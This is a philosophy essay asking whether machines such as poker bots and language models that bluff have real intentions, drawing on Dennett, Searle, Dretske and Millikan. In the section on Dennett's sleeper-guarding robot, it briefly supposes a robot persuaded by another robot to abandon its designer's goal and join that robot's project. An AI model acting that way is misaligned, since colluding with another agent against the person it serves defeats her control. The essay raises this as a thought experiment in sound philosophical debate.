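*Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) notes that these equilibria contain "some elements of deceptive behavior". But Ben may not be giving Anna a false belief. If she knows his strategy, she knows how often he bluffs. Suppose she checks with the queen and he bets. Before the bet, she thought he was equally likely to have the jack or the king. Now she thinks the king is three times as likely, and she is right to think so, given what she knows. If he has the jack, his bet has given her misleading evidence, but she has made no mistake about how he plays.

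Even an observer who could see Ben's cards would not know when he would bluff. If Ben has a king after a check, she can be sure he will bet, which reduces her uncertainty by a full bit compared with guessing. If he has a jack, she knows only that he bets one time in three, which reduces it by about 0.08 bits. Knowing exactly what Ben wants would not improve her predictions, because a player who wants to win must keep his opponent from telling which bets are bluffs. But over 900 hands in which Ben has a jack after a check, she can expect about 300 bluffs, and the number will fall between 272 and 328 about 95% of the time. She also knows what the bluffs are for. A bluffing machine can therefore be usefully predictable from the intentional stance, even though she can hardly predict its individual bluffs.

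### Six numbers and an intention

Ben's whole strategy is six probabilities of putting in a chip, one for each card after a check and one for each card after a bet. A machine could play it perfectly with those six numbers and a random number generator. The numbers are correct because of how opponents would respond to different bets, but none of them represents what an opponent believes, just as a tide table is accurate because of the moon's pull but need not mention the moon.

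So premise 1 may be true of this machine when we describe it broadly, and false when we describe it in more detail. Broadly, the number 1/3 functions as an intention to bluff, since it makes the machine bet a losing card at a profitable rate. But if the opponent were drunk and called every bet, a human player would soon stop bluffing, because she was relying on the belief that he might fold. The machine would go on bluffing, because its six numbers would stay the same. A person's intention also normally fits in with her other plans. A player who decides halfway through the evening to let her nephew win will stop bluffing him, but nothing in the machine could produce such a change.

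Dennett could fairly reply that a player with six numbers is not much of an intentional system. Kuhn poker has too few situations for the player to be voluminously predictable, and the player is closer to a thermostat than to a person. To support premise 1, he needs a robot that plays a richer game.

### How poker programs learned to bluff

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares up to five others with the rest of the table. In the *no-limit* version, players may bet any amount up to all their chips. Even the two-player form that researchers use has more than 10^164 possible positions, so nobody can list a response to each one.

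Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus beat four top professionals at this game in January 2017. Carnegie Mellon University, where they worked, says the match lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands. According to Communications of the ACM, Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands. The *big blind* is the larger of two bets that players must make before seeing any shared cards, and is the usual unit for measuring results. Strong professionals typically win about 5 big blinds per hundred hands.

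The program learned its strategy by playing against itself, using a method called *counterfactual regret minimisation*. It calculated how much more it would have won in each situation by acting differently, kept a running total of these differences (the "regrets") for each action, and chose the actions with the largest totals more often in later rounds.

In Kuhn poker, suppose Ben never bluffs, while Anna always checks and then folds a queen if he bets. Ben loses 1 chip whenever he has a jack. If he bet instead, he would win 1 chip against a queen and lose 2 against a king, an average loss of half a chip. His regret for not bluffing therefore grows, and the program makes him bluff more often. This increases Anna's regret for folding queens, so she starts to call with them, which makes bluffing less profitable. Over many rounds, their average strategies approach the equilibrium.

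Hold'em is too large for this to work directly, so Libratus began with a simplified game that allowed fewer bet sizes and grouped similar hands together. Brown and Sandholm call the resulting strategy a "blueprint" in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. Libratus worked out the details during play, especially in the last two rounds of betting, where the blueprint was coarse. Another algorithm corrected weaknesses in its strategy as the match went on, which frustrated professionals who were trying to find and exploit them. Nobody had to write a rule for when Libratus should bluff, and Sandholm said that none of these techniques relied on expert knowledge or on data from human play.

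Two years later, Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus won at six-player tables. Carnegie Mellon University describes an experiment with 13 professionals in which Pluribus played five of them at a time for 10,000 hands. It won about 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard error of about 2.5. In a separate experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and both lost. Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6-player poker* explains that the program had to balance its bluffs against its bets with strong hands to stay unpredictable, as Anna and Ben do.

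Brown described Pluribus from the intentional stance when he told Popular Science that the AI knows its opponents will fold if it only bets good hands (*Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*). This credits Pluribus with a belief about what other players will come to know. We could instead say, without mentioning beliefs, that it bluffs at rates that did well in self-play.

But programs like these use more than six numbers. When they calculate a new strategy during play, they use probabilities for the hands that each player, including the program itself, might have given the betting so far. A program knows its own cards, so it needs probabilities for its own possible hands only because its opponents don't know them. These probabilities describe what a well-informed opponent should believe about the program's hand, and they affect how it bets. That is fairly close to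 the second-order belief we expect of a human bluffer, and it makes premise 1 much more plausible for these programs than for the Kuhn player.

Pluribus would still fail the test of the drunk who calls every bet, because it did not adapt its strategy to its opponents. *AlphaExploitem* instead trains an agent to exploit opponents who play badly. If such an agent bluffs less against people who rarely fold, its bluffing depends on how the particular opponent behaves, as a human player's intention to bluff does.

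### Language models at the table

Language models are almost the opposite of the Kuhn player. They can write at length about what an opponent believes, but they have played much less well than these programs. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had various models play 5,000 hands each of two-player no-limit hold'em against their company's near-equilibrium program and explain every action. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per hundred hands. The much older GPT-4 lost about 136, twice as many as a player who folds whenever there is a bet to call.

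Provost and colleagues found that the models seemed to choose the best action for the hand they had, without accounting for the other hands they might have had in the same position. GPT-5.3 re-raised an opening bet only with its very best hands, so an alert opponent could tell from a re-raise that its hand was strong. A player who does this can't credibly bluff with a re-raise.

However, we can't tell from the size of the losses how badly the models bluff. Against an equilibrium opponent, a player loses no chips on average by taking an action too often or too rarely, as long as the equilibrium strategy sometimes includes that action, as in the example of Anna's jack. The company's program also did not adjust to its opponents, so it could not exploit a model that bluffed too rarely. Provost and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark only penalises actions that lose chips on average against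 equilibrium play.

Li and colleagues think the models know many principles of poker but often apply the wrong one to a given hand. They had human experts write a library of advice, and gave the model only the parts that applied to each situation, along with a short list of reasonable actions. With this help, GPT-5.5's losses against the same program fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per hundred hands. A critic who thinks machines' intentions are only borrowed from people has a better case with GPT-5.5 than with Libratus, because people wrote down when a bluff would make sense.

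Lin et al. (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, found that training a language model to copy examples and then rewarding individual steps made its reasoning sound more like an expert's, but its play was still inaccurate. They then built ToolPoker, in which the language model consults separate poker-solving software and explains the recommended play. If ToolPoker bluffs, the language model produces the account of what the opponent will think, but the reason for the bet lies largely in the solver's calculation. The solver is therefore a better place to start looking for the state that works like a human intention.

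More public evidence is coming from a tournament that the company dev.fun (2026) opened to automated players in June 2026. The company announced that it would record each player's written reasoning alongside its decisions. Researchers could use these records to check whether a program that describes its bet as a bluff bets differently when it has evidence that its opponent will call.

### Does the robot work for its makers?

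Premise 2, that the robot's states don't serve its makers, doesn't follow from the fact that the robot uses those states to beat them. Someone who sets her alarm clock for six may want only to go on sleeping when it rings. The clock frustrates that desire but still serves the purpose for which she set it. People who build a poker robot likewise want an opponent that will take their chips if it can, and a robot that let them win would disappoint them. So its bluffing them is no evidence that its goals are its own.

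A better defence is that the robot's makers do not supply the particular content of its states. Brown and Sandholm wanted Libratus to win at poker, but they never considered most of the hands it played. When Libratus bluffed on one of those hands, it had estimated what its opponent might hold from the cards, the betting and its own calculations.

*Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) describes the view that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even when its behaviour surprises the designer. Surprise is indeed not enough to show that the agency is the machine's own. A pocket calculator can surprise its designer with the answer to a long sum, but the digits on its screen stand for numbers only because people read them that way. The poker program's estimate, however, affects the size of the next bet whether or not anybody looks at it. This gives Dennett a reason to treat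 the estimate differently from a shopping list, even if the robot never beats its makers.

A machine's maker can also be another machine. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues asked language models to write poker programs, which competed against each other at six-player tables. If a machine's meaning comes from its maker, these programs got theirs from the language models, which presumably got theirs from people. Dennett argues more broadly, using the example of a robot built to keep a sleeping person alive for centuries, that people's own meaning comes from natural selection in a similar way.

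### Does an intention need an "I"?

Baker's objection to premise 1 would apply however well the robot played. As Berkich reconstructs it, she argued that an agent must be able to form intentions, and that forming one means thinking and endorsing a thought such as "I shall do A". No description of oneself can replace the "I". For example, Oedipus could demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising he was demanding his own capture. Baker concluded that machines cannot form intentions, because no amount of third-person information about oneself gives one the thought "that's me".

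Berkich replies that this requirement is too strong even for people. He imagines a caveman called Thog who sees a sabre-toothed tiger and scrambles up a tree. Thog climbs the tree intentionally, but he would probably die if he first had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the tiger". Berkich prefers Davidson's account, on which a person acts intentionally when a desire and a suitable belief cause the action in the right way. The agent may need a belief that is in fact about itself, but it doesn't need to think of itself as "I".

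A poker robot needs a belief of this sort, or something with the same function. Suppose the robot is playing seat three, and its memory contains the fact that seat three holds a jack. To play at all, it must use this fact when it chooses its own bets, but not when it predicts what the other players will do. That is a very modest kind of self-reference, but it seems to be enough for poker. Baker herself later allowed that a dog can reason from its own point of view without any concept of itself, as when it digs where it buried a bone. She also came to deny that being made for a purpose makes artefacts inferior to natural objects.

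Berkich's reply leaves consciousness aside. He thinks roboticists would be daft, at present, to claim that there is something it is like to be one of their robots. So critics have named something that human players have and the robot probably lacks. Premise 3 is then true only if a player can intend to bluff without feeling anything.

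## Does any mind have original intentionality?

An encyclopedia contains information only because people wrote it and other people can read it. Dennett and Haugeland imagine loading the whole text into a computer that answers typed questions. A naive user might think she was corresponding with somebody, but the computer is still a reference work, and its one goal, to answer correctly, came from its makers. They say this example can persuade people that every machine, including the chess computer and the poker robot, has only derived intentionality, but that it is not really an argument for that conclusion.

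That conclusion would make the sufficiency claim false, and philosophers who disagree about much else accept it. In 1985, while discussing with Fodor how a mental state can misrepresent something, Dennett suggested starting with the simple case of a vending machine that accepts a *slug*, or worthless metal disc, as a coin. Fodor, who Dennett had assumed was on his side, answered that the case was irrelevant because Searle was at least right that such artefacts have only derived intentionality.

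Dretske had already cited Searle with approval. In his view, even the most sophisticated computers lack something essential to a rational agent. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) argued that computers do not really process numerical information, because symbols are information only if they are relevant to whatever is manipulating them. For example, a payroll program prints an employee's salary, but the figure matters only to her and her employer.

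### The Chinese room

Searle's best-known argument, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), is about understanding a language. He imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which characters to hand out in response to those he receives, identifying every character by its shape alone. The people outside call some of the writing they pass in "stories" and some "questions", and they call what he passes out "answers". His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. He does everything a computer running the same program would do, so he concludes that running the program would not give the computer any understanding either.

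The characters have meaning only for the people outside. Searle says the same of computers in general, whose apparent intentionality is "solely in the minds" of the people who program and use them. We say an automatic door "knows" when to open because we naturally extend our own intentionality to the tools that serve our purposes. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, Searle thinks all linguistic meaning also rests on the more basic intentionality of the mind or brain.

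Searle thinks that giving the computer a body makes no difference. He imagines that his room is inside a robot and that, without his knowing it, some of the characters he receives come from the robot's television camera and some of those he hands out move its legs. He still only matches shapes, and he says that the robot has no intentional states.

A common reply is that Searle looks for understanding in the man, when it belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. In a 1982 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Dennett compared Searle to someone who looks for the part of a person that enjoys pizza. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that everything in the system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer is less decisive than it sounds, because part of a person can do things that she cannot. Her visual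 system uses small differences between the images in her two eyes to work out how far away a ball is, even if she knows no geometry.

But Searle also has a simpler objection, that neither the man nor the system has any way to attach meaning to the characters. Anyone who thinks the system understands a story about hamburgers should be able to say what connects its symbols with hamburgers. For a computer that only exchanges text, that connection is hard to explain without mentioning the people who write and read the text. We can say more about a robot that has to find its own fuel, since some of its internal states will regularly lead it to fuel whether or not anyone reads them.

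### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett built his answer around the kind of machine that Fodor had dismissed. He and Haugeland describe an American soft-drink machine with a device that accepts US quarters. They call the device a *two-bitser* ("two bits" is slang for a quarter). When someone puts in a quarter, the device normally goes into a physical state, Q, which one might translate as "I have just received a genuine US quarter". It sometimes goes into Q for a slug or rejects a good quarter. Someone who knew enough about its workings could identify exactly which kind of slug, K, would fool it every time.

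K-slugs then produce state Q by physical law, just as quarters do. Nothing about the device itself makes it a detector of quarters that K-slugs can fool rather than a detector of quarters and K-slugs that works perfectly. We count accepting a slug as a mistake because the people who built, own and use the machine want it to collect quarters. If slugs are rare, they may put up with the mistakes because a more sensitive device would cost more than it saved.

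Suppose the owners now move the machine to Panama. The Panamanian quarter-balboa has a different design from the US quarter, but a coin dealer told Dennett that standard vending machines could not distinguish quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters, because American mints had struck them from the same metal stock. The machine therefore works in Panama without any adjustment. Its accepting state is physically the same as before, but accepting a US quarter now counts as a mistake.

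| What puts the device into its accepting state | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| A US quarter | correct | mistake |
| A quarter-balboa | mistake | correct |
| A K-slug | mistake | mistake |

The state used to mean "US quarter here now" and has come to mean "quarter-balboa here now", although nothing inside the machine has changed.

It is not obvious when the meaning changed. After ten years of service in America, the machine might correctly detect the first quarter-balboa it receives, or it might mistake the coin for a quarter out of something like habit. Dennett says this depends on how the machine got to Panama. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, then the first one counts as a correct detection. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and its later ones acquire a meaning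 once somebody sees how useful it is and starts using it for that purpose. This would be true even if the machine had an internal counter whose total still included the American coins.

Dennett expected Searle, Fodor and Dretske to accept all of this, because for them talk of what a vending machine "means" was only a figure of speech, but to object when he applied the same rules to people. Suppose a man called Jones looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. Without his noticing, somebody moves him to a planet that has no horses but does have "schmorses", which only a trained biologist could tell from horses. When Jones sees a schmorse, he might wrongly believe it is a horse, or he might have begun to have true beliefs about schmorses. Dennett's opponents think there must be a fact about which belief Jones has, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks it may be a matter of interpretation,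 as with the vending machine.

The case of Jones is rather strained, but Dennett has a more ordinary example. The members of a tribe use the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas they find in their marshes. All the glug they have found so far was methane. A visitor shows them some acetylene, and they call that glug too. If "glug" means methane, they have made a mistake, but if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon, they are right. They know no chemistry, and nothing they have said or done favours one meaning over the other. Dennett says there was no answer as to which they meant until someone taught them the difference, and this seems sensible. So at least some human beliefs are inexact in the same way as the vending machine's state.

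### A robot that guards a sleeper

A vending machine can do so little that few people would object to denying it beliefs. Dennett therefore asks what someone would have to build if she wanted to live in the twenty-fifth century and could get there only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. The capsule would need power and protection for more than four hundred years. She couldn't rely on her children or grandchildren, who would be dead long before then, or on later descendants, who might not care about her.

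She could put the capsule in a fixed building on a well-chosen site, but then it could not move if somebody built a motorway there. Putting it inside a giant robot that can look for energy and get out of danger would be safer but much harder. The two options correspond roughly to plants and animals. Since the sleeper will be unconscious, she cannot steer the robot, so it has to make its own plans as conditions change. If other people have had the same idea, it will have to compete with their robots for fuel and water, or form alliances with them when that helps.

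A robot like this would need to keep track of its own internal states, and it could probably report on them and hold a conversation. It would work out subsidiary goals, some of which might take a century to complete. The designer can try to make every such goal serve her survival, but she can't guarantee it. While she sleeps, another robot might persuade hers to stop guarding her and join its own project. Her robot would then be doing something she never wanted and would have been horrified by.

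Anyone who thinks that all artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that this robot never really decides, sees or plans anything. Dennett's argument against this view has five steps:

1. Somebody designed the robot to serve a purpose that was not its own, which was to keep her alive.
2. If this makes all of the robot's intentionality derived, then anything designed to serve a purpose not its own has only derived intentionality.
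3. Natural selection designed people, in effect, to preserve their genes.
4. So if the robot has only derived intentionality, people have only derived intentionality too.
5. If people have original intentionality in spite of their origin, then such an origin does not rule it out, and the robot may have it as well.

Step 3 comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who in 1976 described living things as "survival machines" for genes. Genes cannot respond quickly to danger, but they build bodies and brains that can. People may ignore the goal that explains why they exist, for example by using contraception or dying for a cause, much as the robot deserts its sleeper.

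Someone who argues that the chess computer's goals are only its builders' goals, because they built it, has no good reply to this argument. Searle does, because his objection doesn't depend on the computer being man-made. He says that an artefact with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could obviously think, and he leaves open whether Martians might think with brains made of something else. He denies only that running a program is enough for thinking. He can therefore reject step 2 by saying that people and the robot differ in what goes on inside them, whatever their origins.

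Dennett pressed Searle on this in their 1982 exchange. He reported that Searle had conceded in conversation that a computer program could, in principle, control a human body as well as a brain does. If that body would still have no mind, brains must have some further power that never shows up in behaviour, and Dennett asked what that power could be. Searle answered that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed while working on different principles. Block's table showed that the same behaviour can indeed be produced in different ways, but an engineer can say how the two locomotives differ. Searle says only that brains cause mental states, as the behaviour of molecules causes water to be liquid, and that anything else with mental states would need equivalent powers. Until somebody identifies those powers, we cannot tell whether the sleeper's robot has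 them.

### Can natural selection give anything a meaning?

Genes cannot reason, and natural selection has no foresight. Dennett himself says that natural selection involves no representation, so it is a strange source for the meaning of our thoughts.

In 1984 the philosopher Ruth Millikan offered an account of how a signal can be mistaken even though nobody designed it or uses it to mean anything. A thing's *proper function*, in her sense, is roughly whatever its ancestors did that explains why they kept being copied. A heart pumps blood and also makes a rhythmic sound, but animals with hearts had more offspring because of the pumping, so pumping is the heart's proper function. A heart that stops has failed to do what it is for, even if nobody ever wanted it to pump. Internal signals can have proper functions too. If a signal has helped generations of rabbits by sending them underground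 when a hawk was near, then it is mistaken when a paper kite sets it off.

Dennett goes further and treats natural selection as having a kind of intentionality. His argument uses the test that separated believing Jones harmless from believing the Mad Strangler harmless. His example, from a biochemistry textbook, is an enzyme that helps to assemble proteins and makes an error only about once in 3,000 times, because it corrects its own errors. The enzyme has no concept of error. But the ability to correct spread because the things it removed were errors, not because they happened to fit some other description. Dennett argues that natural selection therefore "recognised" errors as errors, though it never represented them.

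This seems to prove too little. Suppose a bridge collapses under the heaviest lorry of the day, which is also the only red one. It collapsed because the lorry was heavy, not because it was red, even though both descriptions pick out the same lorry. Explanations generally depend on how we describe the cause, and nobody concludes from this that bridges recognise weight. Millikan can explain functions by what happened to an animal's ancestors, without comparing evolution to a mind.

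Searle rejects it for a different reason. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compares three uses of the word "thirsty". If he says that he is thirsty, he is reporting a real state, which has *intrinsic* intentionality because it includes a desire to drink. If he says that his lawn is thirsty, he means only that it is dry. He calls this *as-if* intentionality, which is not a kind of intentionality at all. If he says that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty", he is speaking literally. The sentence has real intentionality, but it is *derived*, because the sentence has this meaning only because French speakers use it that way.

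Searle thinks that anyone who gives up the difference between intrinsic and as-if intentionality will have to say that everything has a mind. A falling stone, for example, would want to reach the centre of the earth and would follow the law of falling bodies as a rule to get there. Dennett's definition avoids this result because, as with the lectern, attributing the desire adds nothing to what we could already predict. Searle's other example is more awkward for Dennett. He quotes a pharmacology journal that calls the gut a highly intelligent organ with a "decision making ability" because it senses the amount and chemistry of the food inside it and adjusts its contractions. Thinking of the gut this way may well help a physiologist, so Dennett would have to call it a very modest intentional system, while Searle takes it as obvious that the gut decides nothing.

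Searle's three cases also show that Dennett uses "derived" in two senses. A French sentence derives its meaning from speakers who already mean something. If natural selection means nothing, human thoughts cannot derive their intentionality from it in that sense. Steps 1 and 3 of the robot argument differ in the same way, because the sleeper designed the robot with her survival in mind, while natural selection has no aims.

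Dennett admits that his view makes the literal depend on the metaphorical, and he tries to turn this into an advantage. If every meaning came from an earlier one, the series would go back forever, so it must start with something that does not itself represent anything, as natural selection does not. He concludes that if any intentionality deserves to be called original, it is that of natural selection, and that a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper. The point about the series is good, but it doesn't support this conclusion. If meaning can arise from something that has none, it may begin with the thoughts and perceptions of animals, and we need not attribute it to the process that produced them.

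Dennett therefore has not shown that people have only derived intentionality. The other half of his argument, that a thing's origin does not stop it from having original intentionality, is much stronger. Breeders have redesigned hens to lay far more eggs than their wild ancestors, but nobody thinks that a hen's perception of grain gets its content from the breeders. Parents may have a child so that somebody will take over the farm, but the child's thoughts are still her own. Similarly, the sleeper's robot might turn aside in 2250 because a hillside is about to give way, even though its designer never thought about that hillside. Libratus's makers likewise never thought about most of the hands it played.

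One could still object that hens could see before anyone bred them, whereas engineers decided which of the robot's signals would stand for an obstacle and which for fuel. That difference is real when the robot leaves the workshop, but whether it lasts for four centuries depends on how much the robot can learn.

### Learning as a source of meaning

Dretske's own theory centers on learning, but it begins with simple cases in which one thing indicates another. *Robot Intentionality IV*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, reports his view that even a compass has original intentionality of a thin kind, because its needle points to magnetic north whether or not anyone reads it. But a compass cannot indicate wrongly. If a stronger magnet is nearby, the needle indicates that magnet's field instead. Likewise, if a short circuit makes a doorbell ring, the ring does not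 indicate that someone is pressing the button, even if it was meant to.

Beliefs can be false, so a theory of belief has to explain how a state can misrepresent something. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, quotes Dretske as saying that this matters because a system's ability to get things right amounts to something like meaning only if it can also get them wrong. A doorbell can arguably misrepresent, but only because people gave it the job of signaling visitors. Dretske needed states whose jobs do not depend on anyone's purposes.

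He thought an animal could acquire such states by learning. Suppose a rat is in a certain brain state whenever a light is on, and pressing a lever brings food only when the light is on. With practice, that brain state comes to make the rat press the lever. The state acquired this role because it indicated that the light was on, and nobody had to assign the role.

This also helps with the worry that what a belief is about has no effect on anyone's behaviour. The course notes explain the worry by comparing a person to a vending machine, which responds to a coin's size, weight and metal but not to its value. A brain similarly responds to the physical properties of its own states. But if the rat's brain came to connect one state with pressing because the state indicated light, what the state was about does help to explain why the rat presses now.

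Dretske, whom Dennett counted among his opponents, told Dennett that his own account would apply to the sleeper's robot as well. He thought we could build an artefact that *acquired* original intentionality, though not one that had it from the moment it was made. The functions its engineers gave it would be theirs, however well they foresaw its surroundings, but its states could gain functions of their own once it had adjusted to the world by trial and error.

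Fodor objected that the account requires a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be mistaken. Suppose the robot spends a hundred days learning to recognise charging stations, all of which have blue lamps. On day 101 it drives up to a shop with a blue sign and finds no power. If its training ended on day 100, it has made a mistake. If it is still learning, the shop is one more example, and its state may mean "charging station or blue sign", in which case it has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because one can excuse any error by adding another "or" to what the state means.

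The line is vague, but childhood also ends at no particular moment, and there are still children and adults. A more serious problem is that a hundred days of blue lamps fit "charging station" and "blue light" equally well, so how often the state occurred with each cannot decide between them. But only the charging stations gave the robot power, which explains why it kept going back. One can therefore say that the state is about charging stations, and that the visit to the shop was a mistake even if the robot was still learning. This amounts to adopting something like Millikan's account, since it determines what the state is about by the success that explains why the state has its role.

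Dretske also accepted that his theory leaves no room for innate beliefs. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest, which it cannot have learned to do. Dretske accepted that it has no beliefs about the eggs, and it is hard to think that the chick knows what it is doing. Dennett objects that natural selection is also a trial-and-error process. If a signal can acquire a function because of its successes during an animal's life, then an inherited signal can acquire one because of its successes in earlier generations. Dretske would need a reason to count only the individual's successes, and the idea of a function does not provide one. He might have appealed to flexibility, since an animal can usually unlearn a learned behavior that stops working, whereas the cuckoo would presumably push out the egg again.

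Fodor's own solution does not appeal to functions. He observed that a person who mistakes a cow for a horse says "horse" only because the word is already connected with horses. If horses did not cause people to say "horse", cows would not either, but horses would still cause it if cows never did. He concluded that the word means horse and that using it for a cow is an error. Dennett asks how Fodor knows that the word's basic connection is with horses alone rather than with anything that looks like a horse. Fodor could appeal to the word's function, which he wanted to avoid, or say that he just knows what he means.

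### How exact does meaning have to be?

Many people feel that they just know what they mean. Kripke expressed this feeling with an imagined arithmetic function called "quus", which gives the same answers as "plus" for every sum a particular person has ever worked out but different answers for some larger numbers. Her past answers don't show that she meant plus rather than quus, yet it seems bizarre to suggest that she doesn't know directly which one she meant. Millikan calls the view that we have this sort of guaranteed access to our own meanings *meaning rationalism*, and both she and Dennett reject it.

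The tribe in the marshes shows why confidence of this kind is weak evidence. Any member could look inward and report with complete certainty that by "glug" she means glug. This wouldn't tell her whether she means methane or any gaseous hydrocarbon, because she has never thought of the difference. A person can be sure of what she means by her own words even if that meaning isn't exact enough to settle every case.

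An organ's function may also leave it unclear exactly what its signals mean. If a frog snaps at a lead pellet, we can say that its eye wrongly signaled a fly, or that its eye correctly signaled a small dark moving thing and later processing made the mistake. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg asked why so many animals, from fish to people, have circuits that respond to left-right symmetry. He suggested that before people built churches and bridges, almost the only things with this symmetry were other animals facing the viewer. The circuit might therefore signal "someone is looking at you", although it detects only a symmetrical shape. Dennett thinks this describes the signal better than "symmetrical shape" does, because it explains why a fish gets ready to flee. But he sees no fact that would decide whether the signal means "predator" or "predator, rival or mate".

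Dennett is less consistent about whether the answers to these questions depend on the past at all. In discussing Panama, he agrees with Millikan that the machine's first acceptance has a meaning only if somebody selected the machine for the job. Later in the same essay, he says that the franchise holder's choice is only one more event that needs interpreting, since the franchise holder may be a fool. Someone trying to make a pocket watch might produce a useless watch that is also a superb paperweight. He recommends working out what a thing is for from what it does well, and paying less attention to what its makers said. The panda's "thumb", really an enlarged wrist bone, is a thumb by this standard because the panda handles bamboo with it so well.

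The difference matters for Dennett's theory, in which belief depends only on how well we can predict a thing now. Deciding whether the vending machine's state means "quarter" or "quarter-balboa" would not help anyone predict the machine, since it accepts both coins in either country. If the state still has one of those meanings because of who chose the machine and why, then meaning depends on something besides predictability. Dropping the appeal to history would make his theory more consistent, but he would lose his reason for saying that human intentionality derives from natural selection.

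### Nobody, or robots too?

Dennett concludes that nobody has original intentionality, and Searle complained that on Dennett's view nothing literally has intentional states. Whether Dennett's conclusion follows depends on what "original" means. Some philosophers want our thoughts to have meanings that are perfectly exact, settle every possible case, and do not depend on interpretation. The tribe's word "glug" is good evidence that not all human thoughts are like this, and perhaps none are. But the objection about borrowed meaning needed only a weaker sense, in which a meaning is original if it does not come from any other user or designer. People have original intentionality in this sense, because natural selection neither uses them nor means anything by them. A robot that has learned to look after itself could have it too.

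In *Dennett's Overlooked Originality*, Beisecker (2006) argues that Dennett was much too dismissive of original intentionality and had no need to be. Beisecker shares Dennett's aim of making room for minds in machines, and thinks Dennett has had the better of the argument with his critics. But he worries that Dennett's hostility to every supposed gulf between thinkers and other things has kept Dennett from developing his own theory. He argues that original intentionality can be useful for distinguishing grades of mentality, and that an account that uses it this way can still be recognisably Dennett's.

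The vending machine and the sleeper's robot suggest one place to draw such a distinction. When the vending machine accepts a slug, its owner bears the loss and the machine carries on as before. When the robot drives to a blue sign and finds no power, the robot itself runs short, and it can check the next sign more carefully without a user telling it that something went wrong. Hens, people and some quite simple animals are like the robot in this respect, while thermostats and encyclopedias are not. The difference depends on what a thing can now do about its own errors, so it fits Dennett's advice to look at present abilities. Someone could also discover the difference by predicting the thing's behavior in enough situations.

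This would answer objections based on where the robot's goals came from. It would not satisfy Searle, who could say that the robot only acts as if it needed power, just as his lawn only acts as if it were thirsty. Searle thinks that when he truly says he is thirsty, a conscious feeling of thirst makes the statement true.

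## Must striving be felt to be real, or to matter morally?

A poker robot that bets on a losing hand probably feels nothing when its opponent calls. Several philosophers think that this lack of feeling, or something close to it, means the robot doesn't want to win. The label *felt striving* covers their objections to the sufficiency claim, although they do not all require the same thing. Searle and a group of more recent philosophers tie meaning to consciousness. Hans Jonas and Evan Thompson find real purpose only in living things, which can die. John Haugeland thought that a computer could not understand anything because it could not care.

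### Does meaning depend on consciousness?

Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, defends the *connection principle*, which says that an unconscious state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, because she could wake up and think so. If nothing in a poker robot could ever become conscious, the robot has no intention of its own to bluff, however well its opponents predict its play.

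Searle's argument has six steps, which go roughly like this:

1. Some states really are about something, while others only behave as if they were.
2. A state that really is about something always represents it under some aspect, for example as water rather than as H₂O.
3. No description of behaviour or of nerve cells fully captures this aspect.
4. While a mental state is unconscious, nothing exists in the person except nerve cells and what they are doing.
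5. So an unconscious state can have an aspect only because it could become a conscious thought.
6. An unconscious belief or desire is therefore a feature of the brain that can cause conscious thoughts.

Dennett accepts step 2, which the Mad Strangler example illustrates, but would reject step 3. A man who wants water but has never heard of H₂O will ignore a bottle labelled "H₂O", so the two desires lead to different behaviour. Searle could answer that the man might also ignore the bottle because he thinks it is poisoned, and that further observations would rule out this explanation but never every other one. This is true, but consciousness does not always settle the exact content of a thought either. The marsh tribe were fully conscious when they talked about "glug", and the word's meaning was still inexact.

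The connection principle would also change how psychologists explain things. When a reader turns her head to the left, her eyes turn to the right and keep the page in view. Searle argues that her mind contains no rule for moving her eyes, because she could never become conscious of such a rule. He thinks there is only a nerve mechanism whose function is to keep her gaze steady. He compares this to the change Darwin made in biology, after which biologists could explain why a plant turns towards the sun without attributing a purpose to the plant.

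Many researchers were not persuaded by Searle. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that his only argument is that he can't think of anything except potential consciousness that would distinguish original intentionality from a fake. They add that successful theories of language and perception violate his principle. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether the deep processes they study count as mental. Scientists can set that question aside, but Dennett has to answer it because the sufficiency claim is about which things *really* have beliefs.

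Other philosophers have since built a broader theory on the same idea. Mendelovici and Bourget (2022) explain in *Consciousness and Intentionality* that philosophers had for decades widely assumed that aboutness and felt experience were independent. Defenders of *phenomenal intentionality* hold instead that some states are about things simply because of what it is like to be in them. According to the summary *Phenomenal intentionality* in PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, they think all original intentionality is of this kind.

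Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued for such a view in 2002 by appealing to the experience of understanding a sentence. "Visiting relatives can be boring" may describe relatives who come to stay or the chore of going to see them. The words sound the same either way, but understanding them feels different. Horgan and Tienson think that this difference in experience is a difference in what the thought is about. On this view, a poker robot with no experience would have no such thoughts.

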